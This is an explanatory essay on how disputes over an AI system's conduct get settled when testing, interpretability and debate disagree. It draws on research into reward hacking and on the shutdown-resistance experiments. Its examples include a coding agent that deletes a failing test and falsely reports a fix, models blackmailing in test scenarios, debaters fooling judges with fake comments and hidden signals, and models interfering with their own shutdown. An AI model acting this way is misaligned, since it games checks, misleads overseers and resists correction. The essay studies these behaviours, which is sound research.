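# Who decides when technical methods cannot settle whether an AI system behaved acceptably

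## What it means to judge an AI system's behaviour, and where judging must stop

Technical adjudication is the use of technical methods to decide whether an AI system behaved acceptably. The methods are testing the system, having AI systems debate its conduct, studying its internal computation and examining its records. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers all use them, sometimes before a model's release and sometimes after an incident. Their results can contradict one another, and any of the methods can fail to give an answer. Someone must still decide whether to keep the system, change it or withdraw it. The final arbiter is the person, body or fixed process that makes this decision with no further appeal.

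Suppose a company assigns a coding agent, an AI model that edits and runs software on its own, to fix a fault in a billing program. When one of the program's tests keeps failing, the agent deletes it, runs the others, which pass, and reports that the fault is fixed. The company calls in three evaluators (an evaluator is any person, organisation or AI model that assesses a system's behaviour). The first uses a behavioural test that counts deleting a failing test as cheating, so the agent fails. The second examines the model's internal activity with an interpretability tool and finds no sign of deceptive intent. The third has two AI systems argue the case before a panel of judges, and the judges disagree. The agent is still running, so postponing a decision means keeping it in use.

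Real agents do delete tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) counts this as a known form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without completing the task the reward was supposed to measure.

### The three methods

An evaluation puts a system in a chosen situation and scores what it does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes one called ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule, so a high score is evidence of cheating. Tests of whether a model will misbehave are newer than tests of what it can do, and *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes them as still nascent.

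Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to explain what the model does. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied a situation close to the invented case. They extracted a "task badness" direction, a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger as failures pile up, from everyday stories with no cheating in them. On very hard or impossible coding tasks, the pattern strengthened over the turns before an agent cheated. When the researchers subtracted a moderate amount of it from one model, Qwen, that model cheated less, but when they subtracted more, it began to treat failing tests as passing. In another model, GPT-OSS, the pattern distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures. The company might be able to use a tool like this to learn that its agent was in difficulty when it deleted the test, but whether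 the agent meant to mislead anyone is a separate question.

In a debate protocol, AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, which may be a person or a smaller AI model. The hope is that a capable opponent can refute a false claim more easily than a true one, but this depends heavily on whether the judge can follow the exchange.

### Four questions inside one dispute

The three evaluators disagree less than they seem to, because they have partly answered different questions. The company's dispute involves four questions: what happened, why the agent did it, which standard applies, and who has the authority to decide.

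Teachers of rhetoric drew up a similar list more than two thousand years ago. *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek* (Nadeau, 1959) reconstructs the scheme of Hermagoras of Temnos, in which speakers asked whether there was a problem, what its essence was, how serious it was, and whether this particular body should act on it. Cicero's *De Inventione* gives the example of someone who takes a sacred vessel from a private place. Both sides agree on the act but dispute whether to call it theft or sacrilege. Engineers could disagree in the same way about the deleted test, which one might call cheating and another the removal of an obsolete check. For AI systems, it helps to treat motive as a separate question, because the remedy often depends on it.

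Evidence alone can settle what happened, if it exists and somebody looks in the right place. An agent's own report is a poor guide. In one experiment in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), both programs running the agents reported success, but the tests had passed only because the agent had built a substitute for a missing component. Logs can mislead an auditor too. Manheim and Homewood point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that auditing logs works only if the procedure can identify what took place. These are practical obstacles to establishing the facts. Whether a file was on the disk, for example, does not depend on how evaluators vote.

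Motive is harder to judge, because many motives fit the same behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", separates misalignment, where a system knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, where it causes harm without realising. The difference matters because a filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them would probably contain a confused agent, while one bent on subversion would look for a way round it. The essay collects ten alarming episodes that turned out to have benign, or at least less sinister, explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a test scenario, but in 18% after the experimenters removed a sentence telling it to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

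The same essay describes an investigation that shows how far evidence about motive can go. A model named Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for a class of coding errors to a software library and then commit the change (save it to the project's record). The library was already full of such errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model used a workaround that broke its instructions. The investigators reasoned that if the model was avoiding effort, workarounds should become rarer as the number of errors fell, and they did. If it wrongly believed that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. If it knew it was defying the user, it should have tried to hide the shortcut, for instance by choosing a narrow review of its work that would miss the problem, but the investigators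 found no such tendency. They concluded that the model was really being lazy and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they cautioned that it might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind that case study, says that researchers have no ground truth about why a model acts, so they rely on independent experiments that converge. A model's own account doesn't supply that ground truth. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, even though the environment offered clear evidence of the real internet and the model's actions were consistent with knowing it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, go further and suggest that the facts about current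 language models' beliefs and intentions may, at worst, be underdetermined. If they are right, some disputes about motive have no answer that better methods could find.

Evidence alone cannot determine the standard for judging an AI system's behaviour. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, includes a rubric for reward hacking that scores whether a behaviour was present separately from whether it was effective. If an agent weakens a hidden test, the attempted hack is present but ineffective, because the grading program overwrites the altered file. Another team could reasonably have counted only the hacks that worked, or only the deliberate ones, and would have published a different rate from the same records. Evidence can inform the choice of standard, such as evidence about what happens to companies that tolerate failed attempts. But how much an attempt should matter still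 depends on what people want from the agent and what risk they will accept.

Evidence also cannot give anyone the authority to decide. Research can establish what a contract or statute provides, or which evaluator has the better record. But if the company's safety team, its chief executive and its largest customer each claim the right to make the final decision, measuring the agent further will not settle which of them has that right.

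### Checks on the checkers

The company could next test which of the three methods is most reliable and follow that one, but the test would need a basis of its own.

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest to measure a deception detector's accuracy, and that they lack such examples. Labelling one confidently requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal. They discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. Its reward favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began summarising the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been concealing something from the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex that involved no plan, so nobody can say whether a good detector should flag its behaviour.

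Researchers can test an auditing method on models whose behaviour they planted themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. Because the examiners know what was planted, they can tell that a method has failed when it misses the behaviour. This does not show whether a method that finds planted behaviour will also find behaviour that arose in ordinary training, and a study of that question would itself need trustworthy examples. The sociologist Harry Collins described this kind of loop among physicists and called it the experimenter's regress.

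A chain of checks can end in proof if the company can state precisely what it requires. For example, a computer-checked proof can settle whether a program meets the requirement that it never write outside one folder. The proof doesn't show whether that was the right thing to require, and no one has yet managed to state "did not behave deceptively" that precisely.

The chain can also end in a stopping rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out a procedure for judging from a recorded episode whether an agent acted intentionally. The procedure generates a batch of scenarios close to the original, computes whether each one supports an intentional reading, and repeats with a new batch if the result is unclear. It stops when there is enough evidence for a conclusion or when the number of scenarios passes a limit the user has set. Somebody has to choose that limit and decide how much evidence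 is enough. If the procedure reaches the limit first, it gives no verdict, and the company needs a default rule for what happens while the dispute is unresolved.

Otherwise the chain ends when the people concerned accept a result as good enough and move on. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, thought that science worked this way at its base. Observers keep testing, or start again, until they agree on simple statements of what occurred. If agreement ever became impossible, Popper expected science to collapse into a new "Babel of Tongues".

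Checking is still useful. Aditya and Gerson, who investigated the motives behind several models' suspicious actions, found that agreement between methods with unrelated weaknesses was the closest available substitute for ground truth. A company with five such methods in agreement is far better placed than one with a single detector, but it still has to decide whether five is enough. Methods also sometimes disagree. Hermagoras kept a separate category for questions on which the evidence was so evenly balanced that argument could not settle them, and the company with the split panel is in roughly that position.

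### Final rulings and infallible ones

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a game to argue that even when someone must end a matter by ruling on it, the ruling does not determine the right answer.

At first the game has no official scorer, and the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. This settles disputes quickly, but the scorer may make an honest mistake, be drunk, or cheat, and may record a run when the batsman never moved. Allowing appeals to a higher official only moves the risk, because appeals have to end with someone, and that person is fallible too.

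Hart agrees with the sceptic that the score is whatever the scorer says it is, in the sense that nobody can challenge the ruling for the purposes of the game. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. If the scorer's choice were the only rule, this would be a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", and the scorer could never be wrong because there would be nothing to get right. In the ordinary game, the rule has a core of settled meaning, so everyone on the field can see that a ruling was mistaken even though it counts. The ruling has finality in that it stands whether or not it is correct. Players grant it legitimacy when they abide by it despite thinking it wrong. If bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer abandons the rule, the players either stop accepting the results or find themselves playing scorer's discretion.

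Robert H. Jackson, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, made the point more sharply in *Brown v. Allen* in 1953. The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)* explains that the case concerned how federal courts should review the fairness of state criminal trials when prisoners challenge their detention. Jackson remarked that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some decisions. Those reversals reflect a difference in outlook and do not prove that the higher court does better justice. He added that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. The justices' final say did not come from always being right, he wrote: "we are infallible only because we are final." Read literally, this merges finality and infallibility, which Hart wanted to keep apart. But Jackson's warning about an imagined higher court makes sense only if the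 justices do err, so he and Hart probably agreed more than the remark suggests.

How well the analogy applies to AI depends on how large a settled core the rules have. If the company had told its agent never to touch the tests, deleting them was a clear breach, and any engineer could see that an arbiter who ruled otherwise was wrong. A rule such as "no deceptive intent" has a much smaller settled core. Even games may be less clear-cut than Hart's example implies. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), a law article on baseball umpires, argues that judging a single pitch already involves interpretation, shaped by shared practice and unwritten principles about how people ought to play. The article does not refute Hart, who allowed for doubtful cases at the edge of every rule, but it suggests that an arbiter with only vague standards could end up exercising scorer's discretion without anyone noticing.

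A scorer is appointed before the match, but Hart observed that when courts settle a constitutional question nobody had foreseen, their authority to do so may be accepted only after they have decided. As he put it, "Here all that succeeds is success." The same could easily happen with the first serious dispute over an AI system if no one has agreed beforehand who should rule on it.

### Two strengths of one claim

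The claim to test is that disputes of this kind end in social choice rather than proof. Social choice here means a collective decision by vote, bargain, convention or acceptance, as opposed to demonstration. (The formal theory of such decisions goes by the same name.)

The strong form of the claim is that interests, power or habit decide the outcome rather than evidence, and whoever was going to win anyway uses the findings to support their case. A single well-documented case in which a new finding made the stronger party give way against its own interest would count heavily against this. The weak form is that evidence is not enough. It can rule out answers, sometimes nearly all of them, but people must still decide by some other means which standard to apply and who should rule. A contested case would refute the weak form if the findings alone brought everyone to the same decision, with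 no earlier agreement about what would count or who would rule.

The weak form risks being trivially true, since any procedure depends on somebody's willingness to follow it. It is informative only when it comes with an account of how much the evidence left open. If the company's log had shown that a different program deleted the test, the charge against the agent would have been dropped without an arbiter. But the log confirms that the agent deleted it, so the company still has to decide how much an agent's apparent good faith should excuse, and who has the final say on that question.

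## Debate protocols and the judge they depend on

The third evaluator in the billing dispute had two AI systems argue about the deleted test, and the judges split. A better-designed debate might have led them to agree. How much a better design could help depends on how much of the question the debaters can settle between themselves rather than leave to the judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each agent for beating the other, in the hope that lies will be easier to refute than to defend.

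Their introductory example is a judge deciding where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents leave out the beaches and summer temperatures and follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. If both are strong debaters, each has chosen the best arguments available, so the outcome of that one line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

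### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An example adapted from the same paper shows how the narrowing works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her total between two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the lower half is right and challenges the upper one. Alice splits it again and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second claim, so she claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to name the prime she claims is there. She names 15, and Bob wins because the judge can divide 15 by 3.

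The judge has done four small additions and tested one number. A range of about a million takes 20 halvings, so the judge can decide a dispute over a count that would take too long to do by hand. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. H can answer the questions in the class P without help. If one agent, Alice, can give H a proof to check, H can settle the questions in the class NP. If a second agent, Bob, can reply, Alice wins when she can make a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) for a question q). Each further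 exchange adds another layer of "there is a statement such that, for every reply". When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns belongs to this class, and a novice who cannot say which player has the better position halfway through can still count the score at the end.

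The theorem assumes that both agents play optimally, with unlimited computing power. It also lets the designer choose a judge suited to the problem, such as one that can test a number for primality, whereas people settling a real dispute have to use the judges available to them. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and say that experiments are needed to find out whether humans judge well enough.

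Their own experiment used a small image-recognition program as the judge. The program saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit and identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The liar had to name a false digit at the outset and stick to it. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%, because the liar could change its answer as pixels were revealed.

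*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one agent that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value, and the first agent traces the function step by step. The argument narrows to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is running, which a human can look up without understanding the rest of the change. In a similar debate about the billing agent, the accuser might say that the deleted test covered a rule that is still in the specification, and the defender might reply that a later revision dropped the rule. An engineer could check this by reading the specification.

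### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates about physics questions with human debaters and human judges. The dishonest debaters were evasive and used ambiguous words whose meaning they could change later. The researchers found rules that curbed these tricks, but no remedy for another tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument.

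A debater who has to defend a false answer can build an obfuscated argument by picking a subclaim that sounds relevant, would support the answer, and has about an even chance of being true. The debater says that the subclaim implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true or accumulated enough false premises to support almost anything. Neither the debater nor the honest opponent knows which premises are false.

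Barnes and Christiano illustrate the structure with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. Quick tests show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The opponent knows that one of these claims must be false but would have to factor the number to say reliably which one. The researchers do not expect this trick to fool anyone, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. Their physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like honest ones.

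Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees, and each had about 30 statements with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement over any final statement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. Every step a judge samples from an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step sampled from an obfuscated one. In both cases one debater says there is probably a flaw somewhere, and the other says there probably isn't.

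This undermines the hope that the PSPACE result raised. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, Barnes and Christiano think a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those whose full proof a checker could verify directly. In the billing case, a defender could split "the agent acted in good faith" into 500 statements about successive actions in its log, nearly all of them true. An accuser who was convinced the conclusion was false might still be unable to identify the false statements.

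### Making the debater find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. The prover (Alice) splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator (Bob) assigns a probability to each instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then selects a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she called its direction correctly. The available rewards grow each round, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

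Suppose that Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and that neither player can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These estimates imply that, on average, one of the ten is false, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is wrong. To win, Alice has to point to an estimate that is badly off. She will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points, and if she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She can no longer win by hiding a mistake that nobody can find, because she would need to know where it is to identify Bob's bad estimate.

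The proof shows that Bob, with computation comparable to Alice's, can always produce estimates that she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round must have few of them.

But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If he rates each of ten true steps at 90% and the conclusion needs all ten, his small doubts add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in its parts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

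The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. If eight of 12 studies are favourable, overturning two of the eight leaves a six–six tie. If the two are chosen at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, while the majority is certain to disappear. The conclusion's risk is four times the risk to any one study, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, a chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10. The protocol takes less work than checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

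An unstable argument can lead the protocol to reject a true claim, but a false claim loses on average whether or not the argument for it is stable. The company's defence of its agent could therefore fail even if it were sound, because the argument was unstable. The default rule would then determine whether the agent kept running in the meantime.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability relied on conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others). A revision of July 2026 replaced these with the probability of each subclaim on its own. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it solved the original examples. Barnes argued that it had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty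 was recognising the honest ones among them. Irving largely agreed, and added that Alice and Bob need similar knowledge and ability, because Alice may be able to hide things from Bob if she is a much stronger model.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models on the protocol, starting with one of about a billion parameters, using questions about long reading passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through gradient-based training. They deny that the models' size explains it, but an experiment on models this small cannot rule that out.

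### Experiments with human and AI judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who already had opinions on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, and had them rate factual claims about the disease as true or false. In debate sessions, two copies of the model GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was correct half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

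Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views benefited most from debate. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Sceptical judges finished at 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Debate therefore protected people from a misleading adviser, though they still got three claims in ten wrong. The researchers could count those mistakes because experts had already labelled each claim by checking it against journal articles, whereas a company arguing about its agent has no such labels.

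Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) then studied what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. In the version without a debate, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting fake judge's comments into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

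In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that each solution was wrong and received the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Accuracy under debate also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. Without an answer key, developers cannot see when a model's accuracy has begun to fall, so they cannot know when to stop training.

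In early trials, the critic also fooled the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, which won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with the judge being fooled unless designers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often accepted them. A further rebuttal from the solver recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions well, but it learned only slowly to persuade the judge.

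One way to cope with a weak judge is to make its task easier. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions to which two strong models had independently given different answers, one of them right. In one condition the models debated. In the other they looked for the premise or inference at which their reasoning diverged, and either model could adopt the other's answer. Judges averaged 49.2% accuracy after a debate, no better than chance, and reached 62.1% when the models had tried to resolve the disagreement themselves.

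The judge contributed very little to the higher figure. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When the models talked each other into the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge went along with it. Simply following the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Among the stronger judges they tested, debate came out slightly ahead. They also assume that the models reason honestly, and in a dispute over an AI system's conduct that may be the very thing in doubt. (Judges that are themselves AI models may also share the debaters' mistakes.)

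All these studies score a protocol by whether the verdict is right. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue that a correct verdict does not make the interaction safe. A debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and may choose the one that also serves some other purpose. In the billing dispute, the agent's defender could win fairly with true examples that also made the engineers distrust the monitoring tool that had caught the deletion. The engineers would rule correctly on the test and might then switch off the tool.

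Holland and colleagues analyze a mathematical model of debate in which one side reports a probability at every step and the other can object successfully only if the report is off by more than a set tolerance. The reporting side can nudge each number up or down within the tolerance to signal a hidden fact unrelated to the question. No single nudge changes the verdict, but the information in the transcript about the hidden fact can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent also check for a consistent bias across rounds, which limits this kind of signalling but does not rule out others. The paper shows that such signalling is possible in the model, but experiments would be needed to show whether trained systems learn to do it.

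### The Rootclaim debate

In the winter of 2023–24, a human debate about the origin of COVID-19 took place with money at stake. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes probability estimates on disputed questions. It had concluded that the virus most likely came from a laboratory, and it offered to stake $100,000 on its analysis. Peter Miller, who had studied the subject independently, accepted the challenge and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan.

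The two sides agreed on two judges, the microbiologist Will Van Treuren and the applied mathematician Eric Stansifer. The sides argued on video for about 15 hours over three sessions and also used written material. In February 2024 both judges ruled for Miller and gave lengthy reasons.

Wilf accepted that he had lost the bet, and Miller got the money. But Rootclaim did not change its view of the virus. It criticised how the judges handled probabilities and said the live format favoured the speaker with more details at hand. In a long account of the debate published in March 2024, the writer Scott Alexander compared the odds that participants and observers had put on the two theories. The odds differed by many orders of magnitude, although these people had considered much the same evidence.

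The debaters settled some smaller points, but the judges had to weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence together to answer the whole question, because no single fact they could look up would decide it. Some of the most useful records from the first weeks of the outbreak were also missing. Irving and colleagues had anticipated the problem of missing evidence, remarking that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed.

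Wilf paid because he had agreed in advance to be bound by the two judges, although their findings did not persuade him. His payment therefore does not count against the strong form of the social-choice claim, even though he gave up a large sum after losing an argument about evidence. The judges seem to have decided on the evidence. The case fits the weak form of the claim because the evidence shaped the ruling, but the earlier agreement made it binding, and only for the bet. In January 2025 the CIA, which had no reason to treat the ruling as settling anything, said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely.

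### Which of the four questions a debate can answer

Debate works best for establishing what happened. If the billing agent's log, the specification and the deleted file are all still available, two capable debaters can direct an engineer to the few lines that matter. This requires records that neither debater can forge, and an argument short or robust enough for a flaw to be found.

A debate about a model's motive can organise the evidence, but it has no final step for the judge to check. In the investigation of why Kimi K2 Thinking took a forbidden shortcut, each experiment tested a narrow prediction, and a judge could verify the result. Concluding from those results that "the model was being lazy" means combining several lines of evidence. Such an argument can be stable if the lines are independent and no single one is essential. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can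 tell when lines of evidence are independent.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate treat the human judge's judgements as defining what is correct. Within those analyses the judge therefore cannot be wrong, like the official in Hart's "scorer's discretion". When a reader asked what would happen if people systematically rated cheerful claims as more probable, Irving acknowledged that such a shared bias can corrupt the result even if the debate works as designed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, lists "good human input" among its assumptions.

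Zhang and colleagues instead treat the person as a checker who makes mistakes. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Someone who carries out each check correctly 99% of the time has about a 74% chance of completing 30 without an error. The paper's guarantees apply only to statements that have a definite truth value. "The agent deleted a test that the specification still required" qualifies, but "Deleting the test was acceptable" qualifies only after somebody has said what counts as acceptable.

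The company could hold a debate about that too. It would learn what its judges think after hearing the best arguments on each side, but other judges could reasonably disagree. The company also couldn't use the debate to choose its judges. Wilf and Miller had to agree on theirs before the first session, and the people at the company who claim the final say would also have to agree on judges beforehand.

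## Rival readings of the same behaviour: the shutdown-resistance dispute

The judges of a debate can check a narrow fact more easily than a model's motive. Two groups of researchers met the same difficulty in 2025, when they ran almost the same experiment. They agreed that several AI models had interfered with their own shutdown, but disagreed about why and how worrying it was.

### The first results

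Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down its computer. In 79 of its first 100 runs, o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run. Critics replied that the instructions still conflicted, since no model could both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade then reworded the instruction to tell the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was incomplete. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of those runs.

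To test for something like a wish to survive, Palisade told the models in one variation that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Every model in that test interfered more often. Palisade was cautious about the result because the message was far-fetched and the models had probably recognised it as fiction. The models' own explanations were little help. Many wrote that they had needed to finish the task, but some falsely claimed that their instructions were to override the shutdown.

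### Google DeepMind's simpler explanation

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an investigation by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, began with the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini was warned of a shutdown and did not comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that it did not know which instruction took priority. If so, it should stop resisting once the instructions made the priority clear, or if the shutdown came only after the task was done.

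They rebuilt Palisade's test from its published transcripts and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance warning of a shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after the machine is wiped | 100% |
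| Solve the problems (notice arrives only after the answers are in) | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers accepted that more runs might produce failures. They also expected that altering the test could bring the resistance back. They claimed that behaviour so sensitive to wording is poor evidence of a drive to survive. They classed the danger as one of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

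The clearer wording both put shutdown first and told the model to keep asking for the next problem. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the notice, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier "non-compliance" was therefore a misunderstanding about how to comply.

The two groups also counted resistance differently. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model prevented the shutdown. Google DeepMind counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem, so a model failed if it looked around before complying. This probably helps explain why Gemini complied with Palisade's warning every time but with Google DeepMind's only 84% of the time. It can't be the whole explanation, because some of the remaining 16% were real attempts to stop the shutdown.

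### Palisade's further variants

While Google DeepMind was finishing its report, Palisade published its own trials of clearer wording, which had reduced shutdown resistance but not ended it. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's wording in its version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's own wording.

Palisade later extended the experiment to thirteen models, and Thorstad (2026) summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When they were asked to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told to comply even at the expense of its task, and 2% when it was told that shutdown outranked every other instruction.

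Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the strictest wording. The position of the instruction may explain the gap. Palisade Research had earlier found that models interfered more often when the instruction to allow shutdown came from the developer than from the user, although OpenAI trains its models to put developers first. In February 2026 Palisade reported a demonstration with a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

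Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that the experiments support fears of catastrophe, points out that they cover a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance left after clear instructions. Both points are fair. But Thorstad also relies on Google DeepMind's perfect scores, which came from tests that did not include Grok 4, the model on which clearer wording had worked least well.

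### What the two sides still disputed

By October 2025, Palisade's preferred explanation was that reward-based training had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. This is close to what Google DeepMind had found in Gemini's reasoning. After talking with Nanda, a member of Palisade's team wrote that they agreed the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade had never claimed a general will to survive. The experiments had led the two groups to agree on the main causal question, though neither had the authority to rule on it.

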